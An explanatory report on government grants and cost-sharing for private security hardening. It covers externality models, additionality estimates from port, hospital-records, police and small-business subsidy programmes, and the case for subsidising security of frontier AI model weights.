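# Public Grants and Cost-Sharing for Private Security Hardening

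## Why governments help pay for private security

Public support for private security hardening is money or other help that a government gives companies to protect themselves better. Hardening covers any physical, technical or personnel measure that makes a target harder to attack, steal from or sabotage, such as a fence, an encrypted server or a background check on new staff. In the United States, port terminals, bus lines, hospitals, telecom carriers and electric utilities have all received such help. Some researchers now want to extend it to companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

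Suppose a private company runs a container terminal in an American port. Its perimeter fence is old and its cameras miss part of the quay. Replacing both would cost $3 million. The company calculates that the new equipment would save it $2 million in expected losses, meaning the cost of each possible theft or attack multiplied by its probability, added up over the equipment's life. The equipment would also save another $5 million for shippers whose cargo would be stuck behind a police cordon, the terminal next door that would have to close too, and people who live by the port. Although the $3 million upgrade would prevent $7 million in losses overall, the company declines because it would spend more than it would save.

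Economists call the $5 million an externality, a harm or benefit that a firm leaves out of its calculations because it falls on others.

*Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)*, a funding notice from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), makes terminal operators eligible for grants to buy fences, gates and cameras. A for-profit firm must put up half the cost of its project in cash, a contribution known as the cost share, or match. If a grant covers the other half of a $3 million project, the operator pays $1.5 million for equipment worth $2 million to it, so the purchase makes financial sense. The required share falls to a quarter if the Captain of the Port, a Coast Guard officer, certifies that the project benefits the whole port, as a shared camera system might. This discount reflects the externality, since the public pays more of the bill when more of the benefit goes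 to others. The programme is fairly small. For 2026, DHS expected to spread $95 million over about 200 awards.

### Losses that fall on other people

The same reasoning applies to computer security. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because of externalities. According to the White House's *Fighting Cybersecurity Threats to the Growing Economy*, the costs that a firm does not bear itself fall on its customers, its employees and other firms connected to it.

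*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Lei Zhou, models how much more a firm should spend on security when the harm to other people is counted. In their model, a firm that spends *z* on security faces a breach with probability *S*(*z*), which falls as *z* rises, but by less with each extra dollar. If a breach costs the firm *L*, the firm picks the *z* that minimises *z* + *S*(*z*)*L*. It stops spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. If the breach also costs other people *E*, the best amount for society is the *z* that minimises *z* + *S*(*z*)(*L* + *E*), which is higher than the amount the firm picks.

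Gordon and Loeb had shown earlier that, for the breach curves they considered, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect with no extra security (the exact fraction is 1/*e*). Including the externality raises that ceiling by 37% of the loss that other people expect. So if a firm expects to lose $10 million and outsiders expect to lose $25 million, the ceiling rises from about $3.7 million to about $12.9 million. A firm that considers only its own losses may therefore spend a small fraction of the right amount. But the ceiling also limits what a government should pay for, because even when outsiders' losses are fully counted, spending should stay well below the total expected loss.

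This arithmetic depends on *E*, which is very hard to observe. The terminal operator can estimate its $2 million from at least some records of past thefts, but there are no records of what the neighbours would lose in an attack that has never happened. The size of the error is therefore mostly guesswork, though its direction is reasonably clear.

### One weak member

A separate problem arises when one firm's weakness lets an attacker reach another firm. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, started with the example of an airline, which can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless carrier. They found that when firms are identical, there are two stable outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that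 no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

Suppose ten identical terminals share a harbour. Each has a 10% chance of a direct attack that would cost it $40 million, and a $3 million fence would eliminate that direct risk. Each unfenced terminal also gives attackers a 5% chance of getting through to any given neighbour. A terminal can suffer the $40 million loss only once.

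If the nine other terminals all have fences, a tenth fence saves its owner 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, and is worth buying. If none of the nine has a fence, there is a 37% chance that attackers arrive through a neighbour anyway. The fence then helps only in the other 63% of cases, so its value drops to about $2.5 million and the owner doesn't buy it. With 49 unprotected neighbours, the fence would be worth only about $0.3 million. Kunreuther and Heal describe this effect, writing that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

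In this model, a government may not have to pay for every terminal. Suppose it gets four of the ten to build fences. Each of the remaining six now has five unprotected neighbours, a fence is worth about $3.1 million to it, and all six build at their own expense. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out conditions for this kind of tipping when the firms differ. The result should also last. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, a plain-language account of the research, points out that once every airline checks its bags thoroughly, none has a reason to stop. Paying for all ten fences would cost the government two and a half times as much as paying for four, for the same protection. To save that money, though, it would need to know that four is enough.

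Weak links have led to security rules in real industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes and finds two that grew out of weak links. The first is the electricity grid. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, but some utilities did not fully follow them, and Congress made the standards compulsory after the much larger blackout of 2003. The second is payment cards, where fraud spread through careless merchants and processors, and the industry wrote and enforced its own security rules without waiting for a government to act. Neither set of rules began as a subsidy. A weak link is a reason for somebody to intervene, but showing that taxpayers should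 pay requires a further argument.

### Mandates, liability and subsidies

In the single-terminal example, the fence would cost the operator $1 million more than the operator would gain from it. The government could order the operator to build it, impose a tax or fine of more than $1 million for not building it, or adopt a liability rule that makes the operator compensate its neighbours for their $5 million in losses. It could also pay the operator a subsidy of slightly more than $1 million to build the fence. In theory, any of these policies would get the fence built. Under an order, a tax or fine, or a liability rule, the operator's owners and customers bear the cost, while under a subsidy the public bears some of it.

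A mandate reaches firms that would never apply for a grant, but the government has to keep the rules up to date and the law in force. Federal law used to require high-risk chemical facilities to meet security standards, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one. Mitch and colleagues report that the department in charge went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for these facilities, and that its legal authority lapsed in 2023.

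Liability spares a government from choosing the security measures itself, but it can still push spending in the wrong direction, as Lam (2015) showed in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*. In Lam's model of a software vendor and its customers, a vendor that must pay for all damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. A minimum standard combined with partial liability does better, partly because customers then have a reason to protect themselves too. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

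Subsidies are hard to set because the government doesn't know how much the protection is worth to the firm. A grant for half the cost of the fence gives the terminal $1.5 million when a little over $1 million would have been enough. If the fence was worth $4 million to the operator, the operator would have built it anyway. The grant's additionality, the share that pays for protection that would not otherwise exist, would then be zero.

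Governments can combine these tools. Kunreuther and Heal considered insurance, inspections and coordination alongside fines, subsidies and regulation. It is still unclear which combination protects best. Mitch and colleagues could not firmly conclude which of their seven regimes produced the strongest security, because so little data on the firms' actual security is public.

"Subsidy" itself covers several quite different arrangements:

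| Form | How it works | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive grant | Applicants propose projects, and an agency picks some and pays part of the cost | Taxpayers |
| Formula grant | A government divides a fixed sum among recipients by population, risk or a similar measure | Taxpayers |
| Reimbursement | The firm does the work and then sends the government the bill | Taxpayers |
| Subsidy followed by a penalty | Firms that act early receive payments, and firms that still have not acted later lose money | Taxpayers at first, then the late firms' owners and customers |
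| Incentive rate treatment | A regulator lets a utility earn extra return on a security investment | Ratepayers, meaning the utility's customers |
| Tax credit | The firm subtracts part of its security spending from its tax bill | Taxpayers, through lost revenue |
| In-kind subsidy | The government supplies land, guards, facilities, computing or services | Taxpayers, unless the firm pays a full fee |

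Where a grant requires a match, the firm's owners and customers pay that part.

### AI model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research, but using them takes far less, so someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

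The theft of an AI model's weights can hurt people who have nothing to do with the developer. A company that keeps its weights to itself can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse, but a thief with a copy can remove those limits. The company loses some of its commercial lead, while the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon lose far more. The terminal operator faced the same calculation, but the figure here is much less certain than the $5 million. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear power or electricity, has little history to show how a private firm's security lapse turns into serious public harm.

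They also present the case against government involvement. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, already want to protect their intellectual property, and many have plenty of money and expertise. This is a fair argument that they could pay for security, but a weaker argument that they will. In the terminal example, even a very rich operator would turn down a fence that cost it $3 million and saved it $2 million.

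In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for government-backed AI security, Nevo adds to the externality argument by arguing that a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. The public also benefits less from any single company's good defences when several developers have models of similar ability, because a foreign intelligence service needs to steal from only one of them.

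Discussions of how much protection to buy mostly use a scale from the 2024 RAND report, which sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they are likely to stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, including hackers who attack targets at random. SL2 stops most professionals looking for an easy target, but does not account for dishonest employees. SL3 covers dishonest employees, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top countries can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

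The last step, SL5, requires much more than the one before it. A developer at SL5 keeps its weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security, with protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret material. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers still falls short of SL5.

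The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought that SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, which would make the extra protection of SL5 unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case SL5 would not work against one. Either view, if correct, would weaken the case for a government to help pay for SL5.

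*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five-level scale from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. As with weights, it found that the top two levels might require government support. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. A subsidy that paid only for securing weights would leave these techniques exposed, and a rival state could steal them and use them to train a strong model of its own.

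## Measuring whether public money adds to or replaces private spending

When a government pays half the price of a port fence, it can inspect the fence but not the choice the operator would have made alone. To judge the grant, economists compare the total that goes into protection with the grant and the amount that the firm would have spent without it. Let *G* be the grant, *P*₁ the firm's own spending once it has the grant, and *P*₀ what it would have spent with no grant. Additionality is then

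*A* = (*P*₁ + *G* − *P*₀) / *G*

Suppose a firm would spend $10 million on security without a grant. With a $4 million grant, it spends $8 million of its own money. Total security spending rises from $10 million to $12 million, so *A* is 2/4, or 0.5. The other $2 million of the grant replaces private money, which is called crowding out. Each extra dollar of security spending therefore costs the public $2, or 1/*A* dollars in general.

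*A* would be 0 if the firm had cut its own spending by the full $4 million, and 1 if it had cut nothing. *A* can also exceed 1, because a grant that requires matching funds may lead the firm to spend money it would otherwise have kept. The terminal operator who refuses to build a $3 million fence alone, but builds it when the government pays $1.5 million, has an *A* of 2. If a programme funds equal numbers of such operators and of operators who would have built anyway (an *A* of 0), its average *A* is 1, and inspecting the fences can't show which operators needed the grant.

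A firm's accounts show *P*₁ and *G*, but not *P*₀. The firm can estimate *P*₀ better than anyone else, but it also has the strongest incentive to tell a grant officer that the figure is zero. Researchers therefore estimate *P*₀ from the behaviour of organisations that did not get the money, such as a hospital outside the programme or a city whose application narrowly failed.

### Caps, matches and cash

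Some grants have low additionality because of how they are designed. Suppose a firm finds it worthwhile to spend at most $10 million on its own security. A $4 million grant towards that budget doesn't raise the total, because the next dollar after $10 million still costs the firm a full dollar. The firm spends the grant and $6 million of its own money, and *A* is 0. A capped grant smaller than the firm's planned budget may therefore fund only spending that would have happened anyway, which economists call inframarginal.

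An open-ended match works differently because it lowers the price of the next dollar of protection. Suppose the firm's expected losses, in millions of dollars, are 100/*z* when total security spending is *z*. Without a subsidy, the firm minimises *z* + 100/*z* and spends $10 million. If the government pays half of every dollar without limit, the firm minimises *z*/2 + 100/*z*, and total spending rises to about $14.1 million. The government's half is $7.1 million and the new protection is $4.1 million, so *A* is a bit under 0.6. About 40% of the public money goes on protection that the firm would have bought anyway. If the same match is capped at $4 million, it runs out when total spending reaches $8 million, so the firm still stops at $10 million and *A* falls back to 0.

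In principle, the public share of the cost should equal the share of the losses that falls on others. If a firm bears two-sevenths of the losses from an attack, as the terminal operator did, it will choose the right amount of protection when it also pays two-sevenths of the cost. That implies a public share of 71%, close to the 75% that a port-wide project can get. Because an unlimited match would commit a government to open-ended spending, governments usually set a ceiling. *Impact Evaluation of COPS Grants in Large Cities*, a Heritage Foundation paper, describes the main US grants for hiring police officers as capped matching grants.

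All of this assumes that the firm can raise money for any project that would pay for itself, which a corner shop often can't do. If a firm wants $10 million of security but can raise only $6 million, a $4 million grant lets it spend the full $10 million, and *A* is 1. So a capped grant that wouldn't change a rich firm's security spending can substantially increase a poor firm's.

British ministers used a version of this argument in 2003 when they rejected tax relief for shops that bought security equipment. According to Hansard (2003), the UK parliamentary record, they preferred grants and objected that tax relief would not help businesses too unprofitable to pay corporation tax, arguably the ones that most needed help. But a lack of cash does not hold back every small firm. The Dutch economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Bedrijfsleven & Innovatie, summarising an evaluation of a subsidy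 for digital tools, reported that the money had removed a financing obstacle for about half of the recipients.

### Payments to hospitals for electronic records

Some purchases are all or nothing, such as a hospital's electronic records system. A lump sum can change the decision to buy if it covers the gap between the price and what the system is worth to the hospital. The best-measured case of this kind comes from outside security. In February 2009 the US Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered up to $27 billion to get hospitals to adopt electronic medical records and use them in approved ways. The Act introduced payments before penalties, and proposals for hospital cybersecurity have since followed the same order.

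*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) used differences in hospitals' expected payments to test the effect of the subsidies. A hospital's payment depended on how many patients it discharged and on the shares of its patients covered by Medicare (mostly for older people) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes), so two hospitals of the same size could expect quite different sums. If the payments increased adoption, hospitals with larger payments relative to their operating costs should have started adopting electronic records faster after the Act, but not before it.

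The link between payment size and adoption was stable from 2006 to 2008 and strengthened in 2009 and 2010. For the average hospital without an advanced system, the payments raised the chance of adopting one in a given year by about 70%, from a starting rate of 9.6%. The estimate is imprecise, but the results rule out an increase of less than 22%.

By 2011, 77% of the independent hospitals in the sample had an advanced system, up from 48% in 2008. Dranove and colleagues estimated that 67% would have had one without the payments. By that estimate, the Act added ten adopters per hundred hospitals, while the government paid all 77. At an average of $6.2 million per adopter, each additional adoption cost about $48 million (6.2 × 77/10).

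The same figures give a rough value for *A*. The government paid about $477 million for every hundred hospitals. The researchers put the price of a system at $10 million or more, so ten extra hospitals would have spent at least $100 million, which makes *A* about 0.2. At $20 million a system, *A* would be about 0.4. Both values assume that the other 67 hospitals would have bought the same equipment without the money.

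Paying only the hospitals that would not otherwise have adopted the records would have cost far less, but Dranove and colleagues doubted that this was politically possible, partly because it would have seemed unfair to hospitals that had adopted early. The payments were also meant to encourage proper use of the records, which was required to qualify, and a count of adopters does not measure any improvement in use.

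The same researchers projected that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without the public money. On that estimate, the money led a tenth of the hospitals to adopt about two years earlier. Adopting a security measure two years earlier could be worth a great deal if an attack comes in those two years, but almost nothing if it comes ten years later.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha published a much more favourable result in 2017. They compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for payments to adopt electronic records with 851 that were not, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterwards. The annual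 increase therefore grew by 11 points in the eligible group and 3.2 in the ineligible group, and the difference, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the payments.

An increase of 8 points a year adds up to nearly 40 points over five years, compared with the 10 points that Dranove and colleagues found by 2011. The University of Michigan puts payments to the eligible hospitals at about $21 billion. The later study implies roughly 1,700 extra adopters, so the payments come to around $13 million per extra adopter, about a quarter of the $48 million estimate.

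Much of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. Adler-Milstein and Jha had to assume that, without the money, eligible hospitals would have sped up only as much as ineligible ones. But new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and the ineligible hospitals had barely started. The eligible hospitals were further along, so they might have sped up more even without the money, which would make the 8-point estimate too high. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing eligible hospitals with one another, but their method would miss any effect the Act had on all of them equally, such as through the threat of penalties, so their 10-point estimate may be too low.

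The dates also differ. The later study's before period ran from 2008 to 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and hospitals knew for nearly two of those years that payments were coming. Dranove and colleagues found that the payments were already affecting adoption in those years. Counting that early response as normal behaviour would make the estimated effect too small, a bias in the opposite direction from the one caused by the comparison group.

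Finally, the two teams measured different things. Dranove and colleagues left out hospital chains, children's hospitals and a class of small hospitals with their own payment rules. Nearly half of their sample already met their definition of an advanced system in 2008, so the payments could influence fewer hospitals. The later study (2017) ran to 2015 and used the American Hospital Association's annual survey. Both teams found that the payments changed behaviour, but their estimates of how much of the spending paid for things hospitals would have done anyway range widely. Adler-Milstein herself said it was hard to say whether the programme had been good value.

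### Police, homeland security and research budgets

Money is fungible, so a grant for one purpose can free up the recipient's own money for another. A city can produce a receipt for every camera a grant paid for even if it moved its old camera budget to road repairs. This is called supplanting in grant law, and a rule against it is hard to enforce because proving a breach requires an estimate of *P*₀. In 2005, federal auditors raised concerns about supplanting in port grants to private companies.

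Early studies of grants between governments found that much of the money raised the recipient's spending instead of replacing its own funds, which economists named the flypaper effect. According to *Flypaper or Attractive Recycling?*, newer studies with better methods find substantial but incomplete crowding out. *Do In Kind Grants Stick* (2019) cites an extreme case from Lutz, who found that after New Hampshire reformed its school funding in 1999, local taxes fell by 90 cents for each dollar of grant, which would put *A* at about 0.1. Lutz attributed this partly to the state's direct democracy, which let well-informed voters take the money back as lower taxes.

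Police grants replaced less local spending. From 1994 the US government's Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) programme paid 75% of the cost of new officers. Evans and Owens followed 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001 and found that each officer funded by a grant added 0.7 officers to the local force. Brookings used that figure to estimate that the 17,000 officers funded in 2000 put 11,900 more police on the street. Because the grants covered only three-quarters of each officer's cost, each grant dollar probably added more than 70 cents to police spending. The figure is about 93 cents (0.7 ÷ 0.75) if an extra officer cost a city the same as a funded one.

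That study is weakened by the fact that cities that want a grant may differ from cities that don't. Mello (2017), in *More COPS, Less Crime*, studied a later round of the programme, in which the government scored applications and mostly funded those above a cutoff. Police numbers rose about 3.6% more in cities above the cutoff than in cities below it with similar populations and earlier crime trends. Since all the cities had applied, this is much stronger evidence that the grants added officers the cities would not otherwise have had.

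The results for homeland security grants are less encouraging, and the data are poorer. Kirschner's *Estimating the Fiscal Impacts of the Homeland Security Grants on State* examined over $30 billion that the federal government allocated between 2001 and 2008. Across all fifty states, public safety spending rose slightly, but the increase was not distinguishable from zero. In 35 California counties, the grants were associated with a significant fall in public safety spending, and Kirschner concluded that they had clearly supplanted local money.

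The national result is weak evidence either way. The grants averaged about $4 billion a year, while local police alone cost more than $87 billion a year, according to a figure Mello cites, so ordinary budget changes could hide the effect even if the grants added to spending dollar for dollar. The county result is more worrying, although counties with shrinking budgets may also have been the most eager to spend grant money. The Heritage Foundation's *After the 9/11 Act* argues less convincingly that federal money supplanted state spending, because homeland security stayed at almost the same share of state budgets after the 2001 attacks, but that doesn't show what the states would have spent without federal help.

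Research subsidies are a closer parallel to security grants for firms, because a company that saves money can pay it out to its owners. Dranove and colleagues note that many earlier studies of government subsidies found complete crowding out. They cite Wallsten's 2000 study of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US agencies fund research at small companies. It found that the grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar, an *A* of 0. They also cite Lach's 2002 study of Israeli manufacturers, which found that subsidies greatly increased small firms' own research spending but had no clear effect on that of large firms. Lach's result fits the argument about cash. Wallsten's shows that grants to small firms do not always add to research spending, particularly when an agency picks the projects most likely to succeed, which the firms might have paid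 for themselves.

### Subsidised security for small businesses

Direct evidence on security subsidies for firms is thinner, and much of it is self-reported by recipients. In 2023 and 2024, Finland gave small and medium-sized companies grants of up to €60,000 for cybersecurity technology. Uitto, Halme and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 50 recipients for *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Co-ordination Centre* and got 44 replies. About 28% said they would have done little or none of the work without the grant, and 65% only part of it. Nearly three-quarters said the money brought the work forward by at least a year.

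Those answers suggest high additionality, but companies hoping for another grant have a reason to give them. Uitto and colleagues said their data could not establish a causal effect or its size. They also thought grants of around €20,000 might work as well as the €60,000 maximum. If so, much of the money in the larger grants added little. The UK government's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) used similar survey evidence to credit the programme, which helps academics turn cybersecurity research into companies, with 70% of the resulting investment.

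Bowers (2001), in *Small Business Crime*, described a scheme in Merseyside, in north-west England, that recorded what firms did without a grant. Police officers visited small businesses at high or medium risk of crime and advised them on security. The scheme then offered 46 of them half the cost of alarms, shutters and similar equipment, up to £1,500 each. Only 17 completed the application. Owners blamed complicated forms, short deadlines and having to pay the other half.

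Of the 326 businesses Bowers later had information on, 136 had installed or upgraded security equipment, and only 17 had used the scheme's grants. Among businesses that took part in the scheme but got no grant, just over half upgraded anyway (46 of 88). If the grant recipients would have done the same, about half of the grants went to upgrades that would have happened without them. Because owners matched the grants pound for pound, *A* would still be close to 1. With 17 grants this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a matching requirement can make up for a lot of waste and can also deter firms that are short of cash.

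Governments can screen out the most obvious cases of spending that would have happened without a grant. A Dutch scheme pays half the cost of basic cybersecurity for small firms, up to €1,250. Under the *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken van 28 augustus 2024* (Staatscourant, 2024), officials reject any measure that a firm had in place before applications opened. The rule does not exclude purchases that a firm was already planning to make after that date.

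### Displaced attacks and poor purchases

A grant can add to private spending dollar for dollar and still leave the public no safer, because attackers may move to other targets, which criminologists call displacement. In the earlier example, a firm's $4 million grant produced $2 million of new protection. If each new dollar prevents $3 of losses at that firm, it avoids $6 million in losses. But if the attackers then cause a third of that damage elsewhere, the net saving is $4 million, the same amount the public paid. The subsidy was justified by the benefits of protection to others, but displacement harms them, as when a fence sends burglars next door.

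Ordinary crime moves elsewhere in response to security measures less often than one might expect. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder at a particular place, such as locks and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, while in 27% crime also fell in places or categories that the project did not target. In Merseyside, Bowers saw no sign that burglars had moved to the other businesses in the survey, but could not check properties outside it.

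Crime can also change form. The Home Office's *Business as Usual* found that burglaries of businesses fell by 41% in the British project it evaluated. Thefts from shops increased, but total crime against the businesses still fell by a third. The Home Office also found that repeated attacks tended to move over time to similar premises nearby.

These averages mostly describe opportunistic thieves. They are a poor guide to terrorist groups or foreign intelligence services, which can spend months looking for another way in. If spies need to steal from only one of several companies, the effect of a subsidy depends on how many of those companies it covers, and a programme could protect most of them well and still achieve very little.

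Recipients may also buy the wrong thing or use it badly. In 2001 the British government set aside £15 million to improve security at small shops in poor areas, and more than 12,500 businesses eventually got help. *Tackling crimes against small businesses* (2004) describes one project where spot checks found staff who did not know how to change the tapes in their new cameras, and only five shops were running the system properly. In another project, the manager came back months after installation and found several shutters that still would not lock.

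Crime figures from the same programme were mixed. In a telephone survey, 87% of the funded businesses had suffered a crime in the past year, against 84% of unfunded ones. Among businesses that had been burgled, funded ones averaged 1.4 burglaries and unfunded ones 1.7. Nobody had measured the two groups before the programme began, so the funded businesses may have started out in a worse position.

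More spending sometimes reduces harm. Mello found that in cities where COPS grants raised police numbers by 3.6%, violent crime fell by about 4.8% and property crime by about 3%. Arrests did not rise, which suggests the extra officers deterred crime. Even so, the programme passed his cost-benefit test only under some assumptions. *Community Policing Grants* (2005), a study of an earlier period by GAO, Congress's audit agency, called $7.6 billion of such grants a "modest contributor" to the fall in crime during the 1990s.

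Advice may matter as much as equipment. In Merseyside, the share of businesses burgled fell from 37.5% to 19% among those that took part in the scheme but installed nothing. Among those that bought equipment without taking part, it fell only from 20.5% to 16.4%. This comparison overstates the effect of advice, since the scheme picked businesses that had just had a bad year for burglaries, and many would have had a better one anyway. But expert advice costs little and can stop a firm from spending a grant on the wrong equipment. Ireland now makes a security review a condition of its cybersecurity grants, which NCSC Ireland's *SME Cyber Security Improvement Grant Report* (2025) describes as open only to small and medium-sized firms that already have a report on their security.

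## Port security grants and the firms that received them

The half-price fence in the terminal example comes from the Port Security Grant Program, which Congress first funded in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. By 2011 the programme had allocated almost $2.5 billion. Federal auditors published reviews of it in 2005, 2006, 2011 and 2025. The reviews contain good evidence on how officials chose projects, but much weaker evidence on whether firms would have bought the equipment anyway.

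### From application to award

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, runs the programme with the Coast Guard. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) describes how they handled applications for 2024. FEMA first removed ineligible applicants. Local teams led by the Coast Guard then scored each project against six national goals, such as better cybersecurity and staff training, and against the three scenarios that the port's security committee considered most dangerous, which might include an attack on a ferry or a release of toxic chemicals. The national goals made up 60% of this field score and the local scenarios 40%. A project that helped the whole port had its score raised by 10%.

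A national panel then added 20% if the project mainly served one of DHS's priorities for the year, which in 2024 were cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places. This gave an effectiveness score of up to 100. Finally, FEMA multiplied that by a risk score for the port area, which ran from 1 to 100 and combined the threat of terrorism, the area's vulnerability and the likely consequences of an attack. If *N* is the score for national goals, *L* the score for local vulnerabilities and *R* the risk score, then

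final score = (0.6*N* + 0.4*L*) × 1.1 (if port-wide) × 1.2 (if a national priority) × *R*

Suppose a terminal in a low-risk port, where *R* is 4, proposes a shared system to detect intruders on the port's computer networks. Reviewers give it 70 for national goals and 80 for local vulnerabilities, so its field score is 74. The port-wide bonus raises that to 81.4, and the cybersecurity bonus to 97.7. In a much riskier port, where *R* is 60, another terminal proposes a few more cameras for a quay that already has plenty. Reviewers give the cameras 10 and 5, for a field score of 8 with no bonuses. Multiplying by *R* gives the cameras 480 points and the network system 391. A perfect effectiveness score would have raised the network system only to 400.

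Reviewers score a project's effectiveness by how well it fits a list of goals, not by the share of the port's risk it removes. Multiplying by risk would make sense if the score measured that share, since 8% of a huge risk can be more than 98% of a small one. But a few spare cameras with a score of 8 may remove almost none of a big port's risk. The formula also leaves out the project's price and whether the applicant would have paid for it without a grant. Two identical fences in the same port get the same score even if one applicant has already budgeted for its fence.

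In 2024, 79 of the country's 131 port areas had risk scores so low that even the most effective project there could not have won a grant on points. FEMA partly corrects for this by capping what the riskiest areas can receive (New York and New Jersey's cap was $16.5 million out of $90 million) and by setting aside 5% of the money for strong projects in safer ports. The caps can also favor weaker projects. Los Angeles and Long Beach reached their cap, so a project there needed an effectiveness score of at least 26, while projects with scores as low as 7 won grants in New Orleans and San Francisco, which had not reached theirs.

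Applicants could not have worked out most of this from the funding notice, which omitted the 60/40 split, the multiplication by risk and the 5% set-aside. Federal rules require agencies to publish such details. FEMA officials told GAO they had not known they had to publish all the criteria and their weights, and DHS agreed to correct the notice.

FEMA had not checked whether the 20% bonus worked. In 2020 it wanted half the money to go to cybersecurity, but only 12% went to projects with that as their main purpose. One possible reason is that a 20% bonus can change the order of projects within a port, but it can't make up for a risk score that is a tenth of another port's.

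Winning applicants must then cover a share of the cost, known as the match. Public bodies and non-profits usually cover 25%, the same share as private firms with port-wide projects. No match is required if all the projects under an award cost $25,000 or less in total, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can reduce the match for a worthwhile project that could not otherwise go ahead.

### Grants without a match

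In the early years, private firms could get the full cost of a project from the government. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005) found that officials did not apply an income test, consider whether a purchase was a normal cost of doing business, or require matching funds. Private firms received about $171 million for 572 projects over the first four grant rounds. In the third round, they received more than public bodies did.

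| Round | Awarded | To private firms | Private share | Rules for private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2002 | $9.2 million | 10% | No match |
| 2 | June 2003 | $57.5 million | 34% | No match |
| 3 | December 2003 | $98.4 million | 55% | No match |
| 4 | September 2004 | $6.3 million | 13% | Fortune 500 companies barred |
| 5 | 2005 | $8.2 million | 6% | Half the cost in cash; Fortune 500 companies readmitted |

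In the second and third rounds, 155 private projects received $32.4 million despite below-average scores from a national review board. They made up about a third of the private projects in those rounds. The board gave each project one to five points on each of six criteria, and the inspectors counted any total below 18 out of 30 as below average.

Public bodies did almost as badly, with 103 below-average projects, or roughly three in ten, so private ownership explains little of the problem. A more likely cause is that officials had a lot of money and felt pressure to spend it. They did not dispute that they had moved some second-tier projects into the top category only because money was left. By the end of the third round, 442 of the 452 projects in the top category had received grants.

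The inspectors' examples of private grants are embarrassing to read. More than $25,000 went on cameras and alarms for what they called a "luxurious entertainment pavilion", with a casino, restaurants, a hotel and a spa. Local reviewers had placed this project last out of 61, but the national board ranked it 44th out of 452. Another firm received a grant of just over $2,000 to control who entered its site, which the inspectors thought it could easily have paid for. (Under today's rules a project that small would still need no match.)

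A third grant, of more than $55,000, paid for badges, lights and cameras at a liquefied petroleum gas storage site that already had a badge system. Its parent company had agreed to sell the gas division for $115 million before the grant round opened, and completed the sale for $119 million two months after the award. A privately owned terminal got over $1 million from a related $75 million fund for a system to identify truck drivers, although local reviewers had seen no tangible security value in it beyond making the container business a bit more honest.

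Congress had said it did not want the money to displace existing security spending, but the DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that some grants had replaced existing measures or paid for ordinary business costs. This is a good reason to suspect that the grants crowded out private spending. A casino, for example, has to watch its premises anyway, so it would probably have bought many of its cameras without a grant.

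A firm that can afford security equipment won't necessarily buy it, though. The firm that got $2,000 could have bought its access controls at any time but had not. Its grant may have been poor value, or unfair to firms that had already paid for their own, and may still have added protection that would not otherwise have existed.

The company that owned the gas store was about to sell it and had little reason to improve the site, so the grant may well have paid for lights that the company would never have put up. The grant could have added protection even if, as the inspectors objected, it also improved the company's finances. But the buyer might have installed the lights a few months later anyway, in which case the government paid only to have them sooner.

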